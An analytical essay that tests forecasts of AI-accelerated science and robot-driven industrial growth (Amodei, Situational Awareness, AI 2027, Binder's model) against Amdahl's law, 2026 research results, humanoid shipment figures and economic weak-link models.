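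Situational Awareness suggests that superintelligence would spend less time waiting for experiments, because it would do as much research as possible in simulation and use robots at ten or more times human speed for the rest. AI 2027 goes furthest. By mid-2028 in its scenario, the collective of Agent-5 copies has had a century of thinking time in six months, and its factory designs are generations ahead of human ones. Whether that thinking also produces a century's worth of technology depends on how much of the work has to happen in a laboratory.

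### How much waiting each forecast allows

Computer engineers use a formula called Amdahl's law to work out how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster. It applies just as well to research. Suppose that nobody can shorten a share f of a project's time, and that AI does everything else s times as fast. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (f + (1 − f) / s)

As s grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/f, which no amount of intelligence can exceed.

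| Share of the time that nobody can shorten | Speed-up if AI does the rest 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 25% | 3.1 | 3.9 | 4 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.5% | 9.6 | 67 | 200 |

A century of progress in ten years is a tenfold speed-up, so unavoidable waiting can take up at most 10% of the time that research takes now. For a century of progress in one year, the limit is 1%, even if AI does everything else instantly. If AI did the rest 100 times as fast, the top of the range Amodei gives for the thinking speed of powerful AI, that pace would be possible only with no waiting at all. For Agent-5's century of thought to produce a century of technology in six months, waiting could take up at most 0.5% of current research time.

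The formula is awkward for Amodei too, because a tenfold speed-up is possible only if the unavoidable steps take no more than 10% of the original time. If a drug normally takes twelve years from the first idea to approval, a tenfold speed-up means finishing in about 14 months. Three years of unavoidable trials would limit the speed-up to fourfold. Amodei assumes that very effective drugs could get through trials in about a year, and he relies on running many projects at once for much of the remaining speed-up.

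### More projects at once

Suppose scientists have 100 projects under way and each takes ten years. AI then does nearly all the thinking almost instantly, leaving two years of experiments per project, and society builds enough laboratories to run ten times as many projects.

| | Today | Two-year projects | Two-year projects, ten times as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects finished in ten years | 100 | 500 | 5,000 |
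| First results | Year 10 | Year 2 | Year 2 |
| Longest chain in which each project builds on the last | 1 | 5 | 5 |

Output rises 50-fold, but the longest chain of discoveries that each depend on the one before is only five times as long, because the extra laboratories don't lengthen it. A century of progress is partly such a chain. For example, nobody could have designed an mRNA vaccine before learning how cells read genes. If each step takes ten years today, a century has ten steps, and at two years each they would take twenty years however many laboratories there were. Amodei's forecast therefore relies on his judgement that many, perhaps most, of the big discoveries in biology don't depend on one another.

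AI researchers are also easier to multiply than laboratories. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, cites an estimate that keeping up the historical rate of improvement in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s, because the easier ideas have already been found. They expect effective computing power (chips multiplied by better software) to grow about tenfold a year, so a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers for the same money after little more than a year. They add that this covers only the thinking, and that AI researchers would still have to run experiments and collect data.

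With enough laboratories, AI could also shorten a chain of experiments. Suppose chemists have to make four choices about a new material, with ten options for each. They can test ten options, keep the best and move on to the next choice, which takes four rounds and 40 experiments. Or they can test every combination in a single round, which takes 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 experiments. A much better chemist who could narrow each choice to three options would need only 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 experiments for that single round, about twice as many as testing one choice at a time, but in a quarter of the time.

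So more intelligence can greatly reduce the number of rounds. But this only works if the chemists can list the later options before they see the earlier results, and experiments sometimes matter because they show something nobody had thought of. The one remaining round also takes as long as before.

### Whether people are simply bad at finding ways round

A more general objection to Amodei is that his list of limits describes what slows down human scientists today. A much greater intelligence might get round those limits in ways people can't think of, so their failure to think of any is poor evidence that none exist.

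Situational Awareness, published four months before Amodei's essay, makes a similar argument about AI research rather than biology. A shortage of computing power limits how many experiments researchers can run. Aschenbrenner accepts that the outcome is uncertain, but he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that AI can't get round the shortage "just because it'd be hard for humans to do so".

He supports this with examples rather than only appealing to the unknown. An intern at a leading AI company told him about repeatedly suggesting experiments that a senior researcher said were unnecessary because the results were predictable. AI that had studied millions of past experiments might predict many more results. It might also learn to tell from the first 1% of a training run whether the rest was worth doing.

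Training runs take months, and this delay looks fixed. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* treats it as one of two major obstacles to AI rapidly improving itself, along with limited computing power, which restricts how many experiments can run in parallel. *Situational Awareness* suggests that researchers who had made training ten times as efficient could use the gain to train faster instead of training a bigger model, cutting a three-month run to nine days.

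Aschenbrenner also reports an objection from his friend James Bradbury. At least tens of thousands of academics do machine-learning research, yet perhaps a thousand people at the leading companies are responsible for most of the progress in frontier algorithms. Bradbury attributes this to academics' lack of computing power. If he is right, adding thinkers without adding experiments achieves little. Aschenbrenner replies that most academics weren't working on language models until recently and don't know what the companies have learned. Both points are reasonable, but they also mean the comparison can't show how much extra thinking would help.

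Amodei answers the general objection by treating only some limits, such as the laws of physics, as absolute. He expects intelligence to find ways around the others over time, even if they never disappear completely. The dispute is therefore about how long that takes, and someone usually has to test a new way around an experiment before relying on it.

In ageing research, for example, Amodei suggests that scientists may most need a reliable biomarker, a measurement that would show fairly quickly whether a drug was slowing ageing. To trust such a measurement, they would have to check it against how long people live. AI could do part of this at once by using blood samples frozen decades ago from people whose later health is on record. But a drug can improve a measurement without helping the patient. In the 1980s, doctors gave many heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats,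 which are a warning sign, until a large trial found that some of these drugs increased deaths. The first ageing drugs would probably need long trials for the same reason, even if later ones didn't.

Intelligence also can't replace data that nobody has collected. Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* says the two main limits Aschenbrenner underestimates are data and energy.

The objection weakens any claim that a particular delay is unavoidable, but it is much less useful for setting a date, because an undiscovered workaround might take one year to find or thirty. The timeline in *AI 2027* requires many such workarounds to succeed within about two years.

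### When a simulation can replace an experiment

Situational Awareness gives two examples of such simulations, AlphaFold and "digital twins". AlphaFold is Google DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape. It often predicts in minutes a shape that biologists could spend months or years working out in the laboratory. Amodei admires it too, noting that it did much better than decades of careful physics modelling, though he calls it a narrow tool in a narrow domain.

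AlphaFold replaced many experiments, but only because it could learn from more than 100,000 protein shapes that biologists had worked out experimentally over about half a century. Nobody has a comparable collection showing what thousands of drugs do to the whole human body over twenty years. Amodei writes that even large sets of biological data are often noisy and leave out basic facts, such as which type of cell a protein came from.

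A digital twin is a detailed computer model of a particular machine or factory. Such models should be more useful than simulations in biology, because engineers understand steel and electric motors far better than biologists understand the body. Chip designers already simulate new chips extensively before production, because manufacturing takes months and mistakes are expensive, but many chips still need a second version. Genewein and colleagues expect the amount of simulated data to grow easily with computing power wherever good simulators exist or AI can help write them. But they think work involving physical objects, such as making better AI chips, "cannot be sped up arbitrarily".

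Researchers can sometimes study a convenient substitute for the thing they want to understand. Machines of Loving Grace notes that experiments on artificial neural networks are much easier than experiments on brains, which often require surgery on animals. Researchers found a computational mechanism in AI systems that others later found in mice. The first discovery showed the later researchers what to look for, but they still had to do experiments on mice to find it.

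Engineers can also shorten some experiments by running parts faster or hotter than normal. Doctors can't do the same to a patient to find out sooner whether a drug damages the liver. To test whether a robot's joint will last five years, engineers can run it at ten times its normal speed and see five years' wear in six months. Heat speeds up the ageing of glue and insulation, and a common rule of thumb is that the rate doubles for every 10°C. A part kept 40°C hotter than usual would age about 16 times as fast, so five years' ageing would take less than four months. Too much heat or speed can cause failures that would never happen in normal use, and a better understanding of materials would help engineers recognise them.

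Amodei applies his argument to living things, hardware and materials, but it is weaker for hardware and materials. The unavoidable share of development time is probably much smaller for a robot than for a drug, so slow clinical trials are poor evidence that robots will take many years to develop.

### Mathematics and laboratory science in 2026

Mathematics shows what AI can do when research involves almost no waiting. Mathematicians don't need patients or samples, and a computer can check a proof if somebody writes it in a suitable language. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were solved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than from 1992 to 2025 combined, when the most solved in a single year was four. If the recent pace lasted a full year,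 it would be 16 times the old record and more than 60 times the old average.

In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how hard certain logic problems are for computers. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that the refutation came with a machine-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Genewein and colleagues also list an AI proof that the equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. Software, like mathematics, has few physical delays, and AI translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks.

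The count of solved problems may overstate the lasting speed-up, because AI could be working through problems that were already within reach, and the remaining ones may be harder. But even a third of this pace would be far more than ten times the old average.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) predicted that research would speed up most where it depends on reasoning or simulation, as in mathematics and computational biology, and less where experiments are slow or expensive, as in particle physics and drug development. They still thought AI would probably bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade.

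Protein design is a useful test because it combines fast computer work with a laboratory experiment. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on November 24, 2026, describes how general-purpose models designed new proteins using reasoning and code. 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the numbers. In the first experiment, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to attach to five target proteins. Specialised models then filled in the amino-acid sequences and selected the candidates. OpenAI and the protein company Onava tested 322 designs in the laboratory, and 35 (10.9%) attached to their targets, with at least one success for each target.

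RFdiffusion, a program built specifically for designing proteins, reached 19% in its original paper, although that figure doesn't come from a side-by-side test. The second experiment redesigned parts of existing antibodies, which is probably easier. According to 凤凰网, 70% of the redesigned sequences for six nanobodies (very small antibodies) attached to their targets (128 of 182), as did 66% of the fragments based on five antibodies that doctors use as treatments (179 of 272).

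A success rate of 10.9% means that about nine designs in ten fail, but this costs very little time. If every design has the same independent chance of working, the chance that at least one of n designs works is

1 − 0.891^n

which is about 90% for 20 designs. A laboratory that tested one design at a time would need about nine rounds on average. A laboratory that tests 20 at once will usually need only one. Some targets are harder than others, so the real odds vary, but raising the success rate to 100% would save more materials than time.

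Attaching to a target is also only an early step towards a medicine. The protein might break down in the body, cause dangerous side effects or do no good, and finding out takes much longer than a binding test.

Insilico Medicine found rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring, with the help of AI. In September 2026, the company announced that it had given the drug to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, which is normally the last large trial before approval. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well. Developing a drug typically takes twelve years, so even if AI did all the earlier work instantly, the whole project would be only three to four times as fast.

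Rentosertib's timeline doesn't show how short a trial could be, because the drug is going through today's approval process, and one with much larger benefits might get through sooner. But three years is already longer than *AI 2027* allows between superintelligence and cures for most diseases, so its forecast requires faster trials as well as faster drug discovery.

Chip design depends on physical work more than mathematics does, but less than medicine does. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI has improved the circuits of chips in production. A computer can evaluate such a change quickly, but a factory still takes months to make the chip. Faster design therefore helps most when engineers can try many ideas in software before committing to one.

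Automated laboratories would also remove delays caused by waiting for staff. A laboratory that runs day and night works 168 hours a week instead of 40, or about four times as long, and samples don't sit in the fridge over the weekend. This could greatly speed up work that mostly waits for people, but it would do much less for cell cultures, which already grow at night.

### Results that would favour each side

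Aschenbrenner's case would be much stronger if simulations could predict the results of new experiments. For example, AI could forecast the outcomes of a hundred drug trials and publish the forecasts only after the trials ended. If it got nearly all of them right, including the side effects, regulators would have a good reason to accept smaller or shorter trials. A comparable result for factories would be a new robot, tested only in simulation, that worked reliably on a real production line at the first attempt.

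Amodei's case would be stronger if AI kept producing more and better candidates while the time from the first idea to a working product fell only slightly. To find out, researchers would have to time whole projects. OpenAI's protein tests are a short part of a long project, so even a rise in their success rate from 11% to 90% wouldn't settle the question. If very effective new drugs start to reach patients within about 14 months of the first idea, a tenfold speed-up is realistic even for discoveries that depend on one another. If such drugs still take four years, progress can speed up more than threefold only by running more projects side by side.

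## How fast robots and factories could produce more of themselves

In both *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness*, robots eventually build more robots and factories, so growth depends mainly on how long a set of factories takes to build another set.

### A growth model without workers

In a common textbook formula, output is proportional to the cube root of capital (machines, buildings and equipment) if the number of workers stays the same. Doubling the capital then multiplies output by only 2^(1/3), or about 1.26, because there aren't enough people to run the new machines. If the number of workers doubled as well, output would double.

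If robots do all the work, output instead grows in proportion to capital, at a yearly rate of

g = s / (K/Y) − d

where s is the share of output that people reinvest, K/Y is the capital needed for each dollar of yearly output, and d is the share of capital that wears out in a year. Suppose people reinvest 80% of output, each dollar of yearly output needs $3 of capital, and 5% of the capital wears out each year. Growth is then

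0.80 / 3 − 0.05 = 0.217, or about 22% a year

For the capital stock to double in a year, its growth rate g has to be 1, so the ratio of capital to output, K/Y, has to be 0.80 / 1.05, or about 0.76. Each dollar of capital would have to produce about four times as much as before.

| Share of output reinvested | Growth if a dollar of output needs $3 of capital | If it needs $1.50 | If it needs $0.76 |
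|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.7% | 8% | 21% |
| 50% | 12% | 28% | 61% |
| 80% | 22% | 48% | 100% |

The top left figure is close to the growth of rich countries today, although much of their growth comes from new technology. Replacing workers and reinvesting 80% of output would produce most of the growth in Aschenbrenner's lowest figure, 30%. Reaching 30% at that rate of reinvestment would take about $2.30 of capital per dollar of output. The yearly doubling in *AI 2027* seems to need much better machines as well.

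In the model, ore never gets harder to mine, technology never improves, and new machines start work only at the end of the year. If new machines started immediately, growth would compound within the year, and a yearly doubling would be possible with $1.10 of capital per dollar of output. The model also treats all capital as interchangeable, so a house counts the same as machine tools of equal value. This simplification matters most because a country's capital is largely houses, shops, offices and hospitals, which robots don't need in order to build more robots.

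### Counting what each industry needs

Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* avoids this problem by treating 398 US industries separately, using data on how much equipment each one owns and how quickly that equipment wears out, as well as on what the industry buys from the others. Binder looks for the mix of industries that can grow fastest together if the economy reinvests everything. In that mix, machinery rises from 1% of output today to 17%, construction from 5% to 20%, and basic metals from under 1% to 7%. Robot manufacturing makes up only 1.4%.

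Binder then adds complications one at a time. The doubling times below follow from his growth rates for today's technology:

| What the calculation includes | Doubling time if plants run as they do now | If plants run day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| The cost of robots and computers | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| More expensive mining and energy | 1.4 years | 1.0 year |
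| Construction and delivery delays | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| People consuming part of the output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

So an economy could double almost every year without machines four times as productive as today's, provided that it mostly made machinery, metals and buildings. This is good support for *AI 2027* only if the zones reinvest nearly everything. If people consume a share of output that Binder considers plausible, growth falls to about 38% a year even with plants running day and night, which is closer to Aschenbrenner's lowest figure. Weapons also count as consumption because they can't be used to make more machines. An arms race might persuade governments to build the zones, but making drones would take up factories that could otherwise make machine tools.

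Binder assumes that a mass-produced robot costs $30,000 and expects it to do $260,000 of work a year, so it would pay for itself in six weeks. In his tables, a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 years to 2.1 if plants run as they do now. This seems to contradict his claim in a shorter article that such a rise wouldn't slow growth significantly.

The economy would also need time to reach the fast-growing mix. In Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder simulates this change while keeping people's consumption at its present level. He tracks energy production because everything depends on it and it grows slowly. If plants run day and night and construction delays are realistic, energy production takes about four years to double and roughly two more to double again. In a simpler version of the calculation, the amount invested matters surprisingly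 little because the robot economy reinvests its own output. Total output doubles in about five years if investors put in 13% of GDP every year, and in about twelve if they put in 0.1%.

Part 2 also tests whether taking apart existing buildings and equipment would help. *AI 2027* relies on this for its early growth, but Binder finds that it would save a few months at most. People are still using most of what exists, and a block of flats contains little that a steelworks could use. A car plant is more useful for making robots, so robot production could still start quickly. But his result makes it less likely that the power plants and steelworks supporting that production could grow as quickly.

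Without the extra delay, Binder's simulated economy has about 20 million robots after four years. In *AI 2027*, the zones would pass that number a little over two years after superintelligence. Part of the difference arises because Binder assumes no new technology, while *AI 2027* has superintelligent engineers. But Binder's four years begin when machines can already do every job, whereas the zones in *AI 2027* still have to develop such robots.

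### Forethought's three stages

The *AI 2027* team cites, and basically agrees with, a few pages on the industrial explosion in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. There, MacAskill and Moorhouse say the main barriers to robots that could replace human workers are controlling them and making them cheaply. They expect better AI to solve the control problem and mass production to lower the cost. People would have to help build the first advanced robots, so growth would start fairly gradually. They think that, at current rates of manufacturing robots and factories, output could then double "every few years or even months". That range covers both Aschenbrenner's forecast and the one-year doubling, so agreeing with it doesn't commit the team to much.

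Their example of falling costs is solar power. The price per watt has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976, while total installed capacity has grown more than 100,000-fold. That is nearly 17 doublings, so the price fell by about 27% with each doubling. If robots followed the same curve, a robot that cost $200,000 when 50,000 had been made would cost about $16,000 after eight doublings, when 12.8 million had been made. Robots may not follow it, since a solar panel has no moving parts and a humanoid has dozens of joints. But car makers already produce complicated machines of steel, motors and electronics for about that price, so Binder's figure of $30,000 isn't far-fetched.

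Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar developed the argument in Forethought's longer paper *The Industrial Explosion*, published after *AI 2027*. In the first of their three stages, they argue, AI-directed human labour could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. In the second, robots replace the workers, and the robot economy could copy itself about once a year with current physical technology. In the third, molecular-scale machines could copy themselves in days or weeks.

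The tenfold rise is hard to get from better management alone. Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* cites US data in which a plant near the top of its industry makes about 50% more than the average plant from the same inputs. Binder attributes only a third of such gaps to things AI could supply, such as better management and technical knowledge. The rest of the tenfold rise would have to come from new technology, longer operating hours and people leaving office jobs for physical work. Automating office jobs with AI would free many people, but they would still need machines to work with.

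Davidson and Hadshar's second stage is the best supported stage, and it agrees with Binder's tables. For the third, they extrapolate from past falls in manufacturing costs and from living things, some of which copy themselves within hours. Living things show that fast self-copying is possible, but as Binder points out in Part 4 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, algae can't generate electricity, hold up large structures or move energy over long distances. An economy needs machines that can do all of this, and nobody knows how much more slowly such machines would copy themselves. The robot factories in *AI 2027* don't require the third stage, though something like it would help to explain how they fill large parts of the ocean by early 2030.

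### Construction time and specialised parts

A factory produces nothing while people are building it, and the faster the economy grows, the more this delay costs. Suppose that every new piece of capital takes a time L to start work, and that without the delay the economy would grow at a continuous rate a. The actual rate g then satisfies

g = a × e^(−gL)

because the capital now starting work comes from the output of an earlier, smaller economy. With a delay of six months, the doubling times change as follows:

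| Doubling time without delay | Doubling time with a six-month delay |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 16 months |
| 3 months | 6 months |
| 1 month | 3.4 months |

The machines in the last row are twelve times as productive as those in the first, but they make the economy grow less than five times as fast. A half-year delay is therefore a minor problem for the yearly doubling in *AI 2027*, but a serious one for Aschenbrenner's "multiple doublings a year".

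Aschenbrenner's faster rates are still possible, though. In Part 3, Binder lets each industry choose production methods that suit an economy with cheap labour, and finds a doubling time of four to eight months if the economy reinvests everything. Factories would do without offices, canteens and drivers' cabs. They would use cheaper machines that wear out sooner, since a machine that lasts thirty years has little advantage when the economy doubles every year. They could also go back to older methods. A 1947 steel mill employed many more people than a modern one but needed less machinery for each ton of steel, which would be an advantage if robots did the work. Binder could make comparisons with older data for only 97 of the 398 industries, and he is less confident where he had to compare inflation-adjusted dollar values instead of physical units such as tons.

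The building times in these calculations are fast, but companies have achieved similar ones. Epoch AI reports that Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, and estimates that with unlimited money a new robot factory would take six to nine months in China and two years or more in most Western countries. But converting an existing US car plant takes six to ten months, so the seven months that *AI 2027* implies for conversion would be fast but not unprecedented. Epoch AI also estimates that factories making 10 million humanoids a year would need about 40,000 construction workers and 40,000 to 120,000 operating staff, which a rich country could easily find.

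Parts are a bigger problem. Each joint of a humanoid needs a precision reducer, a set of gears that lets a small, fast motor lift a heavy limb. According to Epoch AI, the world's output of the scarcest kinds would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other industry used any. The zones in *AI 2027* make 12 million robots a year by the end of 2028. If only a tenth of those were humanoids, they would still need more than twice the present supply. Better software can reduce the need for complicated hands, and superintelligence might design joints that use different gears, but someone would then have to build factories for the new design.

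Epoch AI suggests that if demand for robots exploded at the end of 2027, the world could plausibly make 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. Making more than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. The estimate assumes ordinary human managers and leaves out robots that help build robots, so it isn't a limit on what superintelligence could achieve. Still, *AI 2027*'s timeline is about two years ahead of this already ambitious estimate, unless most of its robots are simpler than humanoids.

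After the United States mobilised for the Second World War, its production of fighter planes rose 2.8-fold a year, tanks 4.5-fold and synthetic rubber, which started from almost nothing, 4.7-fold. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* projects a tenfold rise in robot production in four or five months. Superintelligence would have to increase production much faster than in any of these wartime cases, with a product that factories had only just begun to make.

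Binder's model also leaves out queues. He counts the time it takes to make a turbine, but not the years a buyer may wait for a production slot. Leaving them out is reasonable for an economy that already has the right mix of industries, because it would have built enough turbine factories. But an economy still developing that mix would face queues like today's six-year wait for the largest gas turbines.

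### Chips, metals and energy

In the comments on Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one reader suggested that advanced chip plants would be the main bottleneck because they are extremely complicated and slow to build. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital a robot economy needs, so such an economy could start building chip plants early and build more of them. He admitted that he hadn't studied the plants in detail and that his tables might obscure them by grouping them into a larger industry.

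Whether chips would limit robot production depends heavily on how much computing power each robot needs. Binder uses an estimate that one petaflop per second (a million billion calculations per second) is enough to match a human brain. A server with eight AI chips provides about 30 petaflops per second, so it could run about 30 robots at once. Twelve million new robots a year would need 400,000 servers, or 3.2 million chips. But the estimate's plausible range spans a factor of 10,000. If each robot needed 100 times as much computing power, the new robots would need 320 million chips a year, and the supply of chips would limit production. Smaller AI systems that control only a few kinds of movement should need much less computing power.

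Metals look like a smaller problem. Binder expects poorer deposits to require two to three times as much equipment for each ton of copper, and about one and a half times as much for iron. Mining is such a small part of the economy that this would lengthen the doubling time by only about eight days. Aluminium could also replace copper in many motors and power lines.

Oil would run short much sooner. Binder calculates that building an economy four times the size of today's would use up most of the remaining reserves. The robot sector in the earlier example, which starts at 1% of the world economy and doubles every year, would bring the economy to that size in about eight years, so oil wouldn't stop the boom in its first few years. Coal would last much longer, but burning that much would be catastrophic for the climate.

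A robot economy that gave up fossil fuels would need another power source that could expand as quickly as its factories. Part 4 estimates that today's large solar farms must run for about 1.6 years to make up for everything that went into building them. If the whole economy ran on them and reinvested everything, its doubling time would rise from about 7 months to about 17 months. Storing power for the night would lengthen it further, and Binder agreed with a reader that the four hours of batteries he had allowed for in Part 1 weren't enough.

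Better solar power could remove this limit. Most of the material in a solar panel is there to help it survive outdoors for 25 years. Binder sketches a much lighter system that lasts one year and could double in ten days to a month, even counting the factories that make it. It would need a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale, and building enough to supply about five times today's world power use would exhaust known reserves of two ingredients, caesium and iodine. The sketch makes it plausible that energy won't limit growth forever, but for the first few years the robot economy would have to use the panels, turbines and power lines that factories can already make.

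There is plenty of sunlight. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that the light falling on less than 2% of the oceans or deserts carries 100 times as much energy as people use now. Panels that turned a fifth of that light into electricity would need five times the area to supply that much. A hundredfold increase would be nearly seven doublings of energy use.

### Robots at the end of 2026

In the third quarter of 2026, companies shipped over 16,000 humanoid robots worldwide, or about 5,300 a month. Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026), a Russian news report, cites the research firm Counterpoint for the quarterly figure and for a total of over 38,000 for the year so far. Production would have to rise about 19-fold to reach 100,000 a month, the first step in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. *AI 2027* counts new robots of all kinds, not only humanoids,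 so this comparison somewhat overstates the increase required.

Counts of humanoid robot shipments vary a lot. For the first half of the year, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists estimates of 19,100 and over 22,000 for the whole world, and over 30,000 for Chinese companies alone. Tao and Zhang (2026), in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, cite a figure of over 40,000 from a Chinese industry report. The Chinese industry groups have an interest in high numbers and may also define humanoids more broadly.

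Counterpoint's figures imply that shipments have been doubling about every eight months in 2026, somewhat slower than the six-month doubling time Epoch AI found up to 2025. If the eight-month rate continued, production would reach 100,000 a month in the summer of 2029 and a million a month in late 2031. Industry forecasts are lower. TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) reports a projection of 500,000 a year by 2030, or about 42,000 a month.

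Almost none of these robots come from the United States. The market research firm Omdia estimated that Tesla, Figure AI and Agility Robotics each shipped about 150 humanoids in 2025, according to China Economic Review's *China’s Unitree ships more than 5,500 humanoid robots in 2025*. By TechNode's figures, all makers outside China accounted for fewer than 600 robots in the first half of 2026, or under 100 a month. The slowdown ending has American car plants making 100,000 a month in early 2028, so American output would have to rise more than a thousandfold in under two years. A robot boom would be much more likely to start in China, which already has most of the suppliers. The Chinese company AgiBot alone had made 20,000 humanoids by September, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026).

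Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026) reports that robots serving the public in parks, shops and other venues accounted for most of the third-quarter growth in humanoid shipments, so this growth doesn't mean that humanoids are about to start building factories. The Wire China's *China says 100,000 humanoid robots will march off production lines this year* (2026) describes finding customers as harder than making the robots. China made 556,000 ordinary industrial robots in 2025, according to the German research institute MERICS, compared with 12,800 humanoids.

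MERICS also quotes an estimate that humanoids in Chinese factories are "only half as efficient as humans". That alone wouldn't matter much, because a robot that ran around the clock at half a person's speed would do the work of two people on 40-hour weeks. In practice, though, it would need charging, repairs and somebody to step in when it got stuck.

Reliability matters as much as speed. If a robot got each step of a job right 96% of the time and nobody corrected its mistakes, only about two-thirds of products that needed ten steps would come out right. But one person could correct the mistakes of several robots, so robots like this might save a great deal of labour before they could work alone.

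Robots can already do some fairly delicate work. According to Binder, AI systems trained on recordings of people operating robots by remote control can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, using ordinary cameras and simple grippers. Their success with such simple hardware supports Aschenbrenner's view that robotics is largely a software problem. But for a robot economy to copy itself, robots would also have to build and repair machine tools, which involves much harder tasks, such as assembling gearboxes.

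## Whether slow tasks hold back growth in the whole economy

Even if the robot sector doubled every year, hospitals, schools and building sites would grow more slowly. Many economists expect the slowest work to limit growth in the whole economy, which is close to Amodei's point that progress depends on whatever stays scarce. If they are right, AI could transform some industries while GDP growth stays far below Aschenbrenner's 30% a year.

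### Why one slow task can limit the rest

A bakery that delivers every loaf might spend half its budget on baking and half on delivery. If a new oven made baking free and all the bakers retrained as drivers, the bakery could deliver twice as many loaves for the same money. Improving the oven further wouldn't raise output, because each loaf would still need as much driving as before. If the bakers couldn't drive, the bakery would deliver no extra loaves at all.

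Economists call the driving a weak link. When a product needs its tasks in fixed proportions, and tasks that account for a share s of spending become free, output can rise by a factor of at most 1/(1 − s). For the bakery, s is one half, so output can at most double.

Most businesses have some flexibility. The bakery could open a shop and let customers do the travelling. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, measure this flexibility with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is 0 when proportions are fixed. At 1 or above, enough of one thing can make up for a shortage of any other, so making a single task infinitely productive would make output infinite. Jones and Tonetti assume 0.3. If some tasks become infinitely productive and nobody changes jobs, output rises by a factor of

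(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

If all the freed workers and equipment move to the remaining tasks and are as productive as those already there, output rises by a further factor of 1/(1 − s).

| Work that becomes free | Share of GDP | Output if nobody changes jobs | Output if everyone moves to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1.01 times | 1.03 times |
| All cognitive work | 33% | 1.19 times | 1.8 times |
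| Half of all work | 50% | 1.35 times | 2.7 times |
| Nearly all work | 95% | 3.6 times | 72 times |

The last column is too optimistic for the first few years because a laid-off accountant can't immediately work as an electrician. People do eventually find other work, though, so the column before it is too pessimistic for the long run.

In *AI 2027*, GDP growth is "stratospheric" by mid-2028, before there are many robots. If all cognitive work became free within a year, the economy would grow by between 19% and 78% that year, which would fit that description. But this boost could happen only once, and growth would then be slower until robots took over physical work.

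These results depend heavily on σ. If σ is 0.75, free cognitive work would more than triple output even if nobody changed jobs. Korinek, Jones and colleagues use 0.5 in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026) and note that published estimates fall both below and above one.

Jones and Tonetti also find weak links in the past. They estimate that in US business since 1950, machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If companies had kept improving their machines but given them no new tasks after 1950, at least 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. With σ at 0.1, the figure is 57%. The evidence is shakier than these percentages suggest, because they asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when, a step they call "heroic". Computers are a more familiar example. Jones (2026), in *A.I.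 and Our Economic Future*, points out that they are everywhere, yet information technology earns only a few percent of national income because its prices have fallen so fast.

### Nearly complete and complete automation

Jones thinks explosive growth could happen, "but slowly". In the model he built with Tonetti, automation leads to more ideas, which make machines good enough to take over more tasks. If machines keep improving as they have in business as a whole, annual growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060. That impossible result appears only because the model leaves out physical limits.

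Long-run growth depends on whether some tasks always need people. If 3% of tasks do, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people get better at their work. If none do, machines can make more machines without human labor, as in the earlier model of an economy without workers, and growth explodes. In the slower simulation, the two cases look the same for 75 years, so decades of ordinary growth wouldn't show which one would follow.

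In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner accepts the economists' model. He writes that automating 80% of the work people did in 1800 caused no growth explosion because the other 20% became everyone's job and limited growth. But his forecast at first requires complete automation only of AI research. He also expects AI's abilities to be uneven, so that by the time AI matches people at the part of research where it is weakest, it will be far better than they are at the rest. Completing the automation would then bring a large jump in speed. He expects the step from nearly complete to complete automation to take a few years at most.

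This argument supports his prediction of superintelligence but not of 30% growth, because the whole economy contains many more jobs than AI research does. For that growth, he relies on robots to remove the limit set by the number of workers.

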